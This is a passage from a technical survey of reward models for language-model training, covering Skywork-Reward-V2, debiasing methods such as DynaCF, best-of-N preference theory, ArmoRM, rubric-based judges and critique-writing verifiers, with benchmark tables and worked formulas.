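The team trained eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on Qwen3 and Llama base models. Seven used only the 26 million kept pairs, and the eighth, labeled "40M" below, also used swapped pairs. The last column shows results for a single judge that combines the language models that helped with labeling. The RewardBench 2 figures are four-way accuracy, and the averages also include the original RewardBench.

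| Benchmark | INF-ORM (70B) | V2, Qwen3 (0.6B) | V2, Qwen3 (8B) | V2, Llama (8B) | V2, Llama (8B), 40M | Language models as one judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 76.5 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 83.2 |
| PPE, human preference | 64.2 | 65.3 | 70.6 | 77.3 | 79.8 | 75.7 |
| PPE, correctness | 64.4 | 68.3 | 75.1 | 83.4 | 87.2 | 89.6 |
| RMB | 70.5 | 74.5 | 81.2 | 86.4 | 89.3 | 82.6 |
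| RM-Bench | 75.4 | 74.4 | 82.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 89.0 |
| JudgeBench | 70.2 | 67.6 | 73.4 | 80.0 | 83.4 | 87.8 |
| Average | 73.8 | 70.9 | 79.3 | 85.8 | 88.6 | 86.0 |

On average, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version scores 12 points higher than the previous best open model, which is almost nine times its size, and matches the group of language models that labeled much of its data. It does better than those language models on human preferences and on RMB, but worse at judging correctness.

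The Skywork team emphasizes data quality over the strength of the base model, but the base model matters too. The 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen3 versions were trained on the same pairs, yet their scores differ by 6.5 points on average. Their ranking also depends on the test. The Qwen3 version scored seven points higher than the Llama version on the Chinese legal questions in the previous section.

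Contamination is a bigger worry with 40 million pairs from public sources. The team removed every pair that shared a 13-word sequence with a benchmark prompt, then searched the full pairs for matches as short as five words. They had a language model check these matches and found no further contamination. This rules out most copying, but training pairs can still resemble the test without sharing its text. For example, public datasets include votes from Chatbot Arena, the source of PPE's human preferences. Training on 100,000 of these votes alone gave 69.4% on that part of PPE, more than any other public dataset the team tried.

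In a smaller experiment, the team used the reward models to train a policy from Llama 3.1 8B. The policy's average score on four chat benchmarks was 33.2 before reinforcement learning, 31.6 after training with the old 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, and 40.9 after training with the new one.

### Quantity and quality

To separate the effect of quality from that of quantity, the team tracked average benchmark scores through the first stage, using an early pool of 16 million pairs:

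| Training data | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no curation | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and a reward model only | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus swapped pairs | 73.0 | 83.0 |

More data helped very little without curation. Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage did not beat the starting model. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the first 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the pool, outperformed the earlier 70-billion-parameter one. The swapped pairs added four points by the last round, so many of the discarded pairs probably had usable responses but the wrong label. However, the team did not check the discarded pairs closely and warns that some of their labels may have been correct.

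Human annotators improved the average score more than language models alone did, but mainly when the annotators had tools. In a test of the first round, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. Adding the machine-written notes raised it to 72.1, and access to search engines and language models raised it to 74.2. Filtering by language models alone added only 0.1 points.

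Cleaning data this way also removes many of the cases where reasonable people want different things, because annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. This selection suits benchmarks, whose builders also look for clear-cut pairs, but the team acknowledges that the result may not capture minority preferences.

### Shortcuts in scalar models

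Even a clean label does not include the reason one response was better, so a scalar reward model can learn to rely on a surface feature that happens to correlate with the label. This is called shortcut learning. Length bias is one example, and formatting or a warm tone can also mislead a model.

RM-Bench shows how much the first Skywork models relied on presentation. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma version (v0.2) scored 88.9% on Easy pairs, where the correct response also looks better. On Hard pairs, where the wrong response looks better, it scored 42.1%, which is worse than guessing. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same training pairs and got nearly identical results, 87.6% and 42.4%. This suggests that the weakness comes more from the data than from model size. The V2 data raised Hard accuracy to 70.1% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version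 and 86.5% for the Llama version.

Removing one shortcut can create another. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including three from the V2 series, on school math problems. They paired a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length, then with a padded version of the correct answer that was almost three times as long. An older model favored the padded answers, but several newer models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one, possibly because their developers had selected the data to remove a preference for length. All five models also penalized hedging. Their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

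Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases after training. They averaged the model's internal states over long answers and over short ones, took the difference as a direction for length, and removed the component along that direction before the model computed its score. The same method worked for hedging and answer position. It did not work well for sycophancy (favoring answers that agree with the user) or for favoring a particular language model's style.

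### DynaCF

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) addresses shortcuts during training. Before training, simple rules rewrite each chosen response in ways that should change its formatting, wordiness or tone but not its content. For math and code, the rewrite must also keep the same numbers and other key elements. During training, the method repeatedly checks how much the reward model's preference depends on the features the rules changed.

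Let $m$ be the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, and let $m_k$ be the same margin after the $k$-th of $K$ rewrites. The sensitivity of the pair is

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |m - m_k| + \mu\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[m_k < 0].$$

The first term is the average change in the margin. The second adds a penalty, set by $\mu$, for rewrites that make the model prefer the rejected response. The pair's Bradley-Terry loss is then multiplied by the weight

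$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s).$$

If a pair has a margin of 1.0 and two rewrites change it to 0.9 and 0.7, the average change is 0.2 and the preference never flips, so the pair keeps a weight of 0.8. If the rewrites instead change the margin to 0.4 and −0.2, the average change is 0.9 and one rewrite flips the preference, so the weight falls to the minimum of 0.1. The pair stays in the training data but has little influence until the model's preference becomes more stable.

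The team trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, with and without this weighting:

| Benchmark | 4B, standard | 4B, DynaCF | 8B, standard | 8B, DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Easy | 91.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
| RM-Bench, Normal | 74.4 | 78.2 | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| RM-Bench, Hard | 41.3 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 54.4 |
| RewardBench | 83.2 | 85.5 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
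| RewardBench 2 | 63.5 | 66.1 | 67.9 | 68.0 |

The gains are largest on Hard pairs, as expected if the method reduces reliance on style. But the smaller model only reaches chance accuracy, and the larger one barely improves on RewardBench 2. The V2 model built on Qwen3-4B gets 67.9% on Hard pairs. The two training setups differ in other ways too, but better data seems to have helped much more than reweighting.

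The check helped only when it was repeated during training. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.0 overall on RM-Bench with standard training, 66.4 with weights computed once before training, and 73.1 with weights recomputed throughout training. An untrained reward model has not yet learned the shortcuts, so its scores on the rewrites are a poor guide to which pairs will cause problems.

DynaCF rewrites only the chosen responses, so it misses shortcuts in the rejected ones. A rewriting rule can also remove useful content. The formula measures absolute changes in the margin, so a pair whose margin drops from 5 to 4 gets only the minimum weight, even though the model still strongly prefers the right response.

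### Which responses to compare

Developers often generate new pairs by sampling $N$ responses to a prompt and pairing the best with either the worst or a random one of the others. Each Magpie pair contains the best and worst of $N = 5$ responses.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a reward model learns from such pairs, assuming that the judge always identifies the best response correctly. The simplest case draws the rejected response independently from the same distribution. The learned reward is then the logarithm of how much more likely a response is to be the best of $N$ than to appear in a single draw. If $F$ is the share of responses that are no better than a given one, and no single response is very common, this becomes approximately

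$$r = (N - 1)\log F + \text{constant}.$$

A larger $N$ therefore pushes scores further apart. The margin between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median is $(N-1)\log 1.8$, or 0.59 for $N = 2$ and 4.1 for $N = 8$. The order of the responses is correct in both cases. The usual methods, which take both responses from the same sample, approach this kind of result as $N$ grows.

The drawback is that a large $N$ produces few comparisons between mediocre responses, so the reward model learns little about how to rank them. The chosen response is below the median only if all $N$ samples are, which happens 25% of the time for $N = 2$ but only 0.4% of the time for $N = 8$. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a larger $N$ when labels are scarce and each one has to be informative, and a smaller $N$ when generating responses is the main expense.

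They also found that the margin between two responses depends on how many others fall between them in quality. To teach a reward model a particular distinction, a developer can sample more responses of intermediate quality. Experiments on synthetic and real preference data supported both recommendations. If the judge makes mistakes, though, the top-rated response in a large sample may be the one the judge overrates most.

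### Weighting noisy sources

The Skywork pipeline checks whether each label is correct, but a correct label can still be useless for a given purpose. For example, votes on casual chats may not help a reward model judge chemistry answers. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) instead weights each training pair by how it affects results on a small, trusted target set.

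They start with equal weights, train a reward model for a while, and measure its loss on the target set. They then differentiate through the training steps to compute how that loss would change if each training pair had counted slightly more or less. This derivative is called a metagradient. They increase the weight of pairs that lower the target loss, decrease the weight of pairs that raise it, and repeat the process. To avoid storing a weight for every pair, they can instead learn a simple function that computes the weight from a numerical summary of the pair's text. That function also works on new data, and weights learned with a small model can transfer to a larger one.

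In the main comparison, a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model trained on 155,577 votes from Chatbot Arena, and the target was 6,796 expert-labeled or verified pairs in science, math and coding. On separate test pairs, weighting lowered the loss by 15%, to 0.578. TRAK, the best of the methods that select a subset of the data, had a loss of 0.619.

These figures imply a loss of about 0.68 without weighting. A model that gave every pair a probability of 50% would have a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so this small model had learned almost nothing reliable about technical answers from the ordinary Arena votes. Weighting lowered the loss to 0.578, which is still a modest result and corresponds to a typical probability of about 56% for the correct label. Driss and colleagues also report that a weighted mixture of human votes and labels from Gemini 3 Flash worked better than either source alone.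 The method depends on a good target set, since any bias in it will influence the weights.

### The case for and against scalar models

The main advantage of a scalar reward model is that it uses little compute, because it scores each response in one forward pass, a single run through the network. A generative reward model needs another pass for every token of its critique. With good training data, much of the work of careful judgment is done once, before deployment. The 8-billion-parameter V2 model gets about the same average score in one pass as a group of language models that voted repeatedly.

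The scalar models still fall short on hard reasoning. On JudgeBench, OpenAI's o3-mini with high reasoning effort scored 86.2%, compared with 83.4% for the best V2 model. On the coding pairs, o3-mini scored 100% and the V2 model scored 85.7%. Scalar models also gain nothing from repeated judgments, although the gains for generative judges may be small. One such judge, J1-Llama-8B, rose from 59.2% to 61.9% on PPE's correctness questions with a majority vote over 32 judgments. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* combines scalar and generative judging to limit computation.

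A scalar model also gives no reasons for its scores. If it scores a response that calls chocolate harmless for dogs at 1.0 and the correct response at 2.0, a developer cannot tell whether the correct response scored higher because it avoided the dangerous advice or just because it was shorter. To find out, the developer has to rewrite the responses and see how the scores change.

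## ArmoRM and reward scores that a reader can inspect

ArmoRM makes a scalar score easier to inspect by predicting separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and safety, then combining them into one number. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a score that comes 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length. A developer who saw that split would recognize the length bias and could change the weights to remove it.

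ArmoRM learns from the original, separate ratings, which also keep information that preference pairs lose. Many preference datasets begin as absolute ratings, for example from 1 to 5, which developers then convert into pairs. Once converted, a pair rated 5 and 1 gets the same label as a pair rated 3 and 2.

### How ArmoRM computes a score

The team started with a Bradley-Terry reward model built on Llama 3 8B and froze its main network, the backbone, so further training could not change it. The backbone turns a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a vector $f(x, y)$, its internal state at the end of the response. A linear layer maps this vector to 19 ratings $r_1, \dots, r_{19}$, and training minimizes the squared difference between the predicted ratings and those in the data.

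The ratings come from eight datasets with about 585,000 examples in total. The team rescaled all ratings to a range of 0 to 1. No dataset contains all 19 types of rating, so the loss for each example covers only the ratings it has. Because the backbone never changes, the team could compute its vectors once and fit the linear layer on a CPU.

Most of the ratings turned out to correlate strongly with verbosity, which is itself one of the 19. ArmoRM therefore subtracts a multiple of the verbosity rating from each one:

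$$r'_i = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verb}}.$$

The team chose each $\lambda_i$ so that $r'_i$ has zero correlation with verbosity on the UltraFeedback dataset. They used rank correlation, which gives no simple formula for $\lambda_i$. With ordinary linear correlation, $\lambda_i$ would be the covariance of $r_i$ and $r_{\text{verb}}$ divided by the variance of $r_{\text{verb}}$. Suppose $\lambda_i$ is 0.4 for helpfulness. A long response with a helpfulness of 0.90 and a verbosity of 0.75 drops to 0.60, while a short one with 0.80 and 0.25 drops to 0.70 and now ranks higher.

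A small network called the gate then sets the weight of each rating. It sees only the backbone's state at the end of the prompt, so two responses to the same prompt always get the same weights. The weights $g_i(x)$ are never negative and add up to 1, and the final score is

$$R(x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r'_i(x, y).$$

The team froze the backbone and the linear layer, then trained the gate with the Bradley-Terry loss on about a million preference pairs from ten datasets. Scoring a response still takes a single pass through the backbone, because that pass also produces the state that the gate takes as input.

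### A worked example

Take three attributes and two responses, one that answers in full and one that is cautious and leaves out details. Their corrected ratings are as follows:

| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Cautious answer | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

For a math prompt, the gate might give helpfulness a weight of 0.4, correctness 0.5 and safety 0.1. The full answer then scores $0.32 + 0.45 + 0.03 = 0.80$ and the cautious one $0.20 + 0.30 + 0.09 = 0.59$. For a prompt about a dangerous chemical, the weights might be 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The full answer now scores 0.46 and the cautious one 0.79, so the ranking reverses. In practice the ratings would also differ between the two prompts, but keeping them fixed isolates the effect of the gate.

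### Results in 2024 and since

At its release, ArmoRM nearly matched a reward model from NVIDIA that was more than 40 times its size. These are the RewardBench results that Wang, Xiong and colleagues reported:

| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA reward model (340B) | 89.3 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 |
| ArmoRM (8B) | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
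| GPT-4 Turbo as a judge | 84.2 | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Bradley-Terry model that ArmoRM builds on (8B) | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |

ArmoRM beat the model it was built on by more than five points. The two share a backbone, so its internal state must have contained useful information that the original output layer didn't use. But the comparison doesn't show that separate ratings were the reason for the gain. ArmoRM had a lot of extra training data, including 80,000 pairs of step-by-step math solutions, which may account for part of the gain in reasoning. A fairer comparison would be with a single-score output layer trained on the same data.

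*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists ArmoRM at 90.4 on RewardBench, still the highest score in its table, but at 67.7 on RM-Bench, 25 points behind the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2. ArmoRM's RM-Bench scores are 92.4 in safety, 67.8 in chat, 57.5 in math and 53.1 in coding. Since it scores 97.3 on RewardBench's reasoning questions but close to chance on RM-Bench's math and coding, it probably learned to recognize what good solutions look like more than whether they work.

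### What an attribute name means

Each attribute is named after the ratings that the linear layer learned to predict, but its score may depend on something else correlated with those ratings, as the link with verbosity shows. Without the correction for verbosity, a high "helpfulness" score would partly have meant that the response was long.

The correction removes the correlation only across UltraFeedback as a whole, so the correlation can still be positive on one kind of prompt and negative on another. It also subtracts a predicted verbosity rating, which is not the same as the number of words.

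ArmoRM keeps two helpfulness ratings as separate outputs because they measure different things. One comes from HelpSteer, where 200 annotators in the United States scored responses, and the other from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 did the scoring under different guidelines. A reader who sees a high "helpfulness" score needs to know which rating it refers to.

The list of attributes can also have gaps. ArmoRM has five ratings specifically for code: complexity, style, explanation, instruction following and readability. None of them directly measures whether the program runs correctly, which may help explain ArmoRM's score of 53.1 on RM-Bench's coding pairs.

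Wang, Xiong and colleagues evaluated ArmoRM only on RewardBench, which measures accuracy. To test whether each rating measures the property it is named after, a developer could change one property of a response at a time, for example by inserting a factual error without changing the length or tone. If the correctness rating barely changes, or the other ratings change just as much, the name "correctness" is misleading.

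### Contribution contrast

Even with accurate names, the gate's weights alone can give the wrong explanation. Suppose ArmoRM compares the two earlier answers about whether a dog can have chocolate. Response A warns that it is poisonous, and response B calls a small piece harmless. The prompt is about a health risk, so the gate gives most of the weight to safety. But neither response contains insults or dangerous instructions, and both get high safety ratings:

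| Attribute | Weight | Rating of A | Rating of B | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.014 |
| Correctness | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.140 |
| Helpfulness | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.010 |

Correctness accounts for 0.140 of A's total lead of 0.144, but a reader who looked only at the weights would conclude that A won on safety.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, make this objection and propose the product in the last column as the better measure. For component $k$ of a reward model, with weight $g_k$ and score $r_k$, the contribution contrast is

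$$\Delta c_k = g_k(x)\,\big[r_k(x, y_c) - r_k(x, y_r)\big],$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. It is large only if the component has a substantial weight on this prompt and also scores the two responses differently. The contributions of all components add up exactly to the difference in the final score.

The experiments used a different kind of model from ArmoRM, with 20 components, called experts, on top of a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model. It learned from ordinary preference pairs without attribute ratings, so the experts had no names. To describe an expert, the team collected the ten pairs with its largest contribution contrasts, ignoring the sign, and had GPT-5 summarize what the pairs had in common. They also added terms to the training loss that encourage the model to base each decision on few experts, use all the experts, and rely on different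 experts for different pairs.

An earlier method chose the examples by weight alone, which mostly reveals the topic of the prompts. On Reddit data, that method produced a description of one expert as handling requests for legal advice. With contribution contrast, the description of a comparable expert also said that it rewards citations of statutes and practical steps. Another expert scored "blunt, sardonic humor" above polite replies, which a developer would probably want to know before using the model for training.

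In the most controlled test, the team applied three ways of selecting examples to the same trained model. The figures are percentages for the examples that each method ranked highest for each expert:

| Examples ranked by | Expert agrees with the full model | Removing the expert changes the verdict | Expert picks the labeled response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 77.9 | 8.3 | 64.2 |
| Score difference | 85.6 | 7.5 | 64.9 |
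| Contribution contrast | 93.4 | 7.9 | 78.9 |

The high agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because an expert with a large contribution pushes the total in its own direction. Selecting for large contributions therefore almost guarantees agreement. Removing the expert is a better test of whether it determined the outcome, and the three methods are about equal on that test. In more than 90% of cases, removing the expert doesn't change the outcome.

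The written descriptions did improve, though. A language model judged which response in new pairs better fit an expert's description. The rank correlation between these judgments and the expert's behavior was 0.42 on Reddit data, compared with 0.34 for a model trained and described by weights. On a second dataset, it was 0.36 compared with 0.26. Five annotators rating a small sample of experts also scored contribution contrast highest. Still, a correlation of about 0.4 means a description captures only part of what an expert does. The new training terms also lowered the reward model's accuracy by one to two points.

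Wang, Mu and colleagues did not test ArmoRM, but its final score has the same form, so a developer can compute each rating's contribution to it directly from ArmoRM's weights and corrected ratings. The developer could then see which rating decided a comparison, but not whether the "correctness" rating really measures correctness.

### RubricRM and written criteria

Another way to make a reward readable is to write a rubric, or list of criteria, for each prompt. A judge can then use it to evaluate the responses point by point. Unlike a fixed set of 19 attributes, rubrics can have entirely different criteria for requests for poems and requests for medical advice.

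RubricRM, from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, consists of two language models with 8 billion parameters each. One writes the rubric from the prompt alone, and the other reads the prompt, the rubric and both responses and picks the better response. The team built the training data in three steps:

1. A language model receives a prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, and writes criteria that explain the preference. Hard rules state explicit requirements of the prompt, such as a word limit. Principles state general qualities, such as clear reasoning.
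2. The model rewrites anything specific to the topic as a general principle. A criterion may ask for accurate facts but may not state what the facts are.
3. A language model judges the pair again with the rubric in its prompt. The team keeps the rubric only if the verdict matches the original label.

*RubricRM* is most useful when a prompt contains explicit constraints. In one RewardBench example, the response had to describe a character vividly in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other judges picked the longer, more detailed response, which broke the limit. RubricRM's rubric included the limit as a hard rule, and it picked the shorter one. A rubric would help less with the question about dogs and chocolate. It could require an accurate answer, but the judge would still have to know that chocolate is poisonous to dogs.

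RubricRM averaged 70.1% on ten tests, most of them about chat and instruction following. The untrained base model scored 57.7% when prompted to write a rubric and then judge by it, so most of the benefit came from training. Taking a majority vote over five judgments raised RubricRM's average to 73.0%.

The team also measured the effect of rubrics on a judge without special training. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 64.9% without rubrics and 71.3% with rubrics from GPT-4.1 mini. Its score rose from 13.2% to 42.5% on RewardBench 2's precise instruction following questions, but fell from 89.6% to 79.6% on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions. An explicit checklist seems to help when answers must meet strict requirements and to hurt when one answer is better in a more general way.

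A rubric can pass the filter in the third step because the judge would have picked the preferred response anyway, so passing does not prove that the criteria were the reason for the preference. If the original label was wrong, the filter favors a rubric that justifies the error. *CDRRM* (2026) has a model profile each response separately, then writes a rubric from the differences between the profiles, but it uses the same kind of filter.

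### Training the rubric writer and the judge together

RubricRM's rubric writer learns to imitate good rubrics, but nothing in its training measures whether its own rubrics help the judge. Rubric-ARM, from largely the same team, adds this with reinforcement learning. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, start with both models fine-tuned on examples and then alternate between two phases:

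1. The rubric writer stays fixed while the judge trains. The judge earns a reward when its verdict matches the label, and a further reward for addressing every criterion.
2. The judge stays fixed while the rubric writer trains. A rubric earns a reward of 1 if the judge reaches the correct verdict with it, and 0 otherwise.

Both phases use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several outputs for the same input and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average.

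The judge trains first because the rubric writer has a noisier training signal. Let $p(r)$ be the probability that the judge is right when it uses rubric $r$, and let $u(r)$ be the gradient of the log-probability of writing that rubric. For a simplified version of the training algorithm, the variance of the rubric writer's gradient estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(r)(1 - p(r))\,\lVert u(r)\rVert^2\big] + \mathrm{Var}_r\big(p(r)\,u(r)\big).$$

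The first term comes from randomness in the judge's verdict and shrinks as the judge becomes more reliable. The second comes from differences between the sampled rubrics, and is absent from the judge's training because the rubric is fixed there. The proof that the rubric writer has larger total variance than the judge also assumes that the rubric writer's gradients are not much smaller than the judge's.

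Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% on the same ten tests, almost five points more than RubricRM. When the team trained the rubric writer first, the average fell to 72.4%. Most of that drop came from one test, RewardBench 2's precise instruction following, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 24.4%. That test is small, so the general effect of training order may be less than 2.4 points.

The ten tests also leave out most of what a general reward model has to judge. They include no safety questions and only the chat portion of RM-Bench. Chen and colleagues ran the full benchmarks:

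| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench, Safety only | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 90.4 | 90.5 | 67.7 |
| RubricRM | 82.7 | 83.9 | 70.0 |
| Rubric-ARM | 78.3 | 59.3 | 66.2 |
| RIGHTDIFF (8B) | 86.1 | 86.0 | 76.1 |

Here Rubric-ARM does worse than RubricRM, mainly because its safety score is not far above chance. Its reinforcement learning used only general preference data, which may have weakened its judgment of when to refuse. Small differences in the table mean little, because results depend on how a team runs the model. For example, Zhang and colleagues measured RubricRM at 86.7 on RewardBench and 74.0 on RM-Bench, each four points higher than in the table.

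These rubric-based models have not outperformed the best scalar models, even on explicit instructions. On precise instruction following, Rubric-ARM scores 24 points lower than the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, although the Skywork model was trained on far more pairs.

Chen and colleagues argue that a rubric written from the prompt alone often misses how the two responses being compared differ. Their model, RIGHTDIFF, lists the differences between the responses, marks the ones that matter, and writes the rubric from those. DeepSeek-GRM, discussed in a later section, also generates its own principles before judging.

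A readable rubric may not show the real reason for a verdict. Rubric-ARM rewards its rubric writer whenever the judge picks the right response, so a criterion such as "be thorough" can be rewarded just because longer responses won more often in the training data. R-Align, also covered later, uses rubrics to check the judge's reasons as well as its verdict.

### The cost of running two models

RubricRM and Rubric-ARM each need two 8-billion-parameter models in memory, and both models must generate text. On 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, Liu, Xu and colleagues measured 131 seconds for RubricRM, while Xu and colleagues measured 105. Rubric-ARM took 34 seconds, partly because it writes shorter rubrics. Judges of similar size that write out long reasoning took 171 to 260 seconds, except JudgeLRM-7B, which took 26.

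A system can reuse a rubric for every response to the same prompt, because the rubric depends only on the prompt. This saves a lot of computation when a policy generates many responses per prompt, but each response still needs its own judgments. In their reinforcement learning experiment, Xu and colleagues compared each response with one reference response from the same policy, in both orders, and used the share of wins as the reward. Eight responses then require one rubric and 16 written judgments, whereas ArmoRM needs eight forward passes and generates no text. RIGHTDIFF can't reuse a rubric across responses in this way, because its rubric depends on the two responses being compared.

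Some early results suggest that RubricRM can be worth the extra computation for instruction following. Liu, Xu and colleagues used its verdicts to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with direct preference optimization, which trains a policy directly on preference pairs. The policy's score on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, rose from 77.3 to 79.5. Training on ArmoRM's preferences instead lowered the score to 76.0, and training on Rubric-ARM's raised it to 80.4. On InfoBench, which tests more open-ended instructions, the policy trained with ArmoRM scored 83.5, slightly higher than the 83.0 for the one trained with RubricRM. The ArmoRM results come from an earlier paper, so differences in the training setup may account for some of these gaps.

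## Critique-out-Loud and generative verifiers, which write an evaluation before scoring

A scalar reward model scores a response in a single pass through the network, which leaves it little room to check a long calculation or a chain of claims. Two designs from August 2024 have the reward model write an evaluation of the response and then turn that evaluation into a score, whereas the rubric models in the previous section begin by writing criteria for the prompt.

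*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) introduced CLoud, which writes a critique and then computes a scalar score from it. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) introduced GenRM, which checks a solution step by step and uses the probability of the word "Yes" as its score. CLoud learns from preference pairs and covers general requests, while GenRM learns from solutions marked correct or incorrect, so it suits math and similar tasks.

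### How CLoud works

CLoud keeps the language model's word-predicting layer, which scalar reward models drop, as a critique head. It adds a scoring head next to it, and both use the same backbone. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the critique head writes a critique $\hat{c}$, and the scoring head then computes the reward $R$ from the prompt, the response and the critique together:

$$\hat{c} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y), \qquad R = r_\theta(x, y, \hat{c}).$$

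Training requires a critique of every response in the preference data. Human critiques would have been the ideal source, but the team had Llama 3.1 405B write them. The same model also chose the better of two responses to each prompt, both of which came from Llama 3 8B. Training then has two stages:

1. The backbone and the critique head learn to imitate the large model's critiques.
2. The fine-tuned model writes new critiques of all the training responses, which replace the originals. The team adds the scoring head and trains the whole model on the new critiques.

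The second stage uses a joint loss. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ with critiques $\hat{c}_c$ and $\hat{c}_r$, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c, \hat{c}_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r, \hat{c}_r)\big) - \lambda\big[\log p_\theta(\hat{c}_c \mid x, y_c) + \log p_\theta(\hat{c}_r \mid x, y_r)\big].$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, with the critique as an extra input. The second term keeps the critiques probable under the model, so that the model can still write them as it learns to score. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

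CLoud replaces the 405-billion-parameter model's critiques because, in use, its scoring head will receive critiques only from a much smaller model. The smaller model probably misses more errors and praises more wrong answers, so a head trained only on the large model's critiques could learn to rely on critiques too heavily.

Neither term rewards a critique for leading to the right score. The critiques are fixed before the second stage begins, so the first term trains the model to use them but not to write more useful ones. The reinforcement learning methods in a later section address this.

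### CLoud's gains over a scalar model

The team trained CLoud and scalar reward models from Llama 3 base models of two sizes. They also trained versions of CLoud whose scoring head learned from the large model's critiques. They tested the models on RewardBench and with best-of-16 sampling on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. The ArenaHard score is how often the selected response beats one from Llama 3.1 70B. The table shows the difference from the scalar model in percentage points. The rows for the large model's critiques combine two differences that the team reported separately.

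| Measure | Critiques in the second stage | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy | CLoud's own | +4.65 | +5.84 |
| RewardBench accuracy | Large model's | −0.95 | +2.81 |
| Best-of-16 win rate | CLoud's own | +1.84 | +0.89 |
| Best-of-16 win rate | Large model's | −1.47 | −0.67 |

With the large model's critiques, CLoud did worse than the scalar model in three of the four comparisons. Most of the benefit therefore depended on the second stage. With its own critiques, CLoud improved in every RewardBench category, and the 8-billion-parameter version beat the 70-billion-parameter scalar model on chat and safety.

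CLoud's best-of-16 gains on ArenaHard are much smaller than its accuracy gains on RewardBench. Some of the ArenaHard improvement may also come from CLoud learning the preferences of Llama 3.1 405B, which labeled the training pairs, wrote the original critiques and judged the ArenaHard responses. RewardBench avoids this problem because it has its own labels.

The comparison also doesn't separate two possible causes of the difference. CLoud uses more compute for each score, and it received more information in training. Its training data included the large model's reasons for preferring a response, while the scalar model's data included only the preferences.

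The two versions of CLoud averaged roughly 76% and 83% on RewardBench, well below the scalar Skywork-Reward models released a few months later. A five-point gain from critiques is small compared with the gain from better preference data.

### How GenRM turns a word into a score

GenRM has no scoring head. In its simplest form, the model receives a problem, a proposed solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". Fine-tuning teaches it to continue with "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after incorrect ones, using the same next-word loss that trains any language model. The score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes":

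$$r_{\text{direct}}(x, y) = p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y).$$

The probability of "Yes" is more useful than the word alone. If two solutions both get a "Yes", one with a probability of 0.95 and the other with 0.60, best-of-N sampling can still pick the first.

The version with reasoning, GenRM-CoT, first continues from the phrase "Let's verify step by step" and writes a critique $v$. It then answers the same question with the critique in view:

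$$v \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y), \qquad r_{\text{CoT}}(x, y) = p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v).$$

The reported results average this probability over 32 critiques of each solution, a form of voting that the section on DeepSeek-GRM explains.

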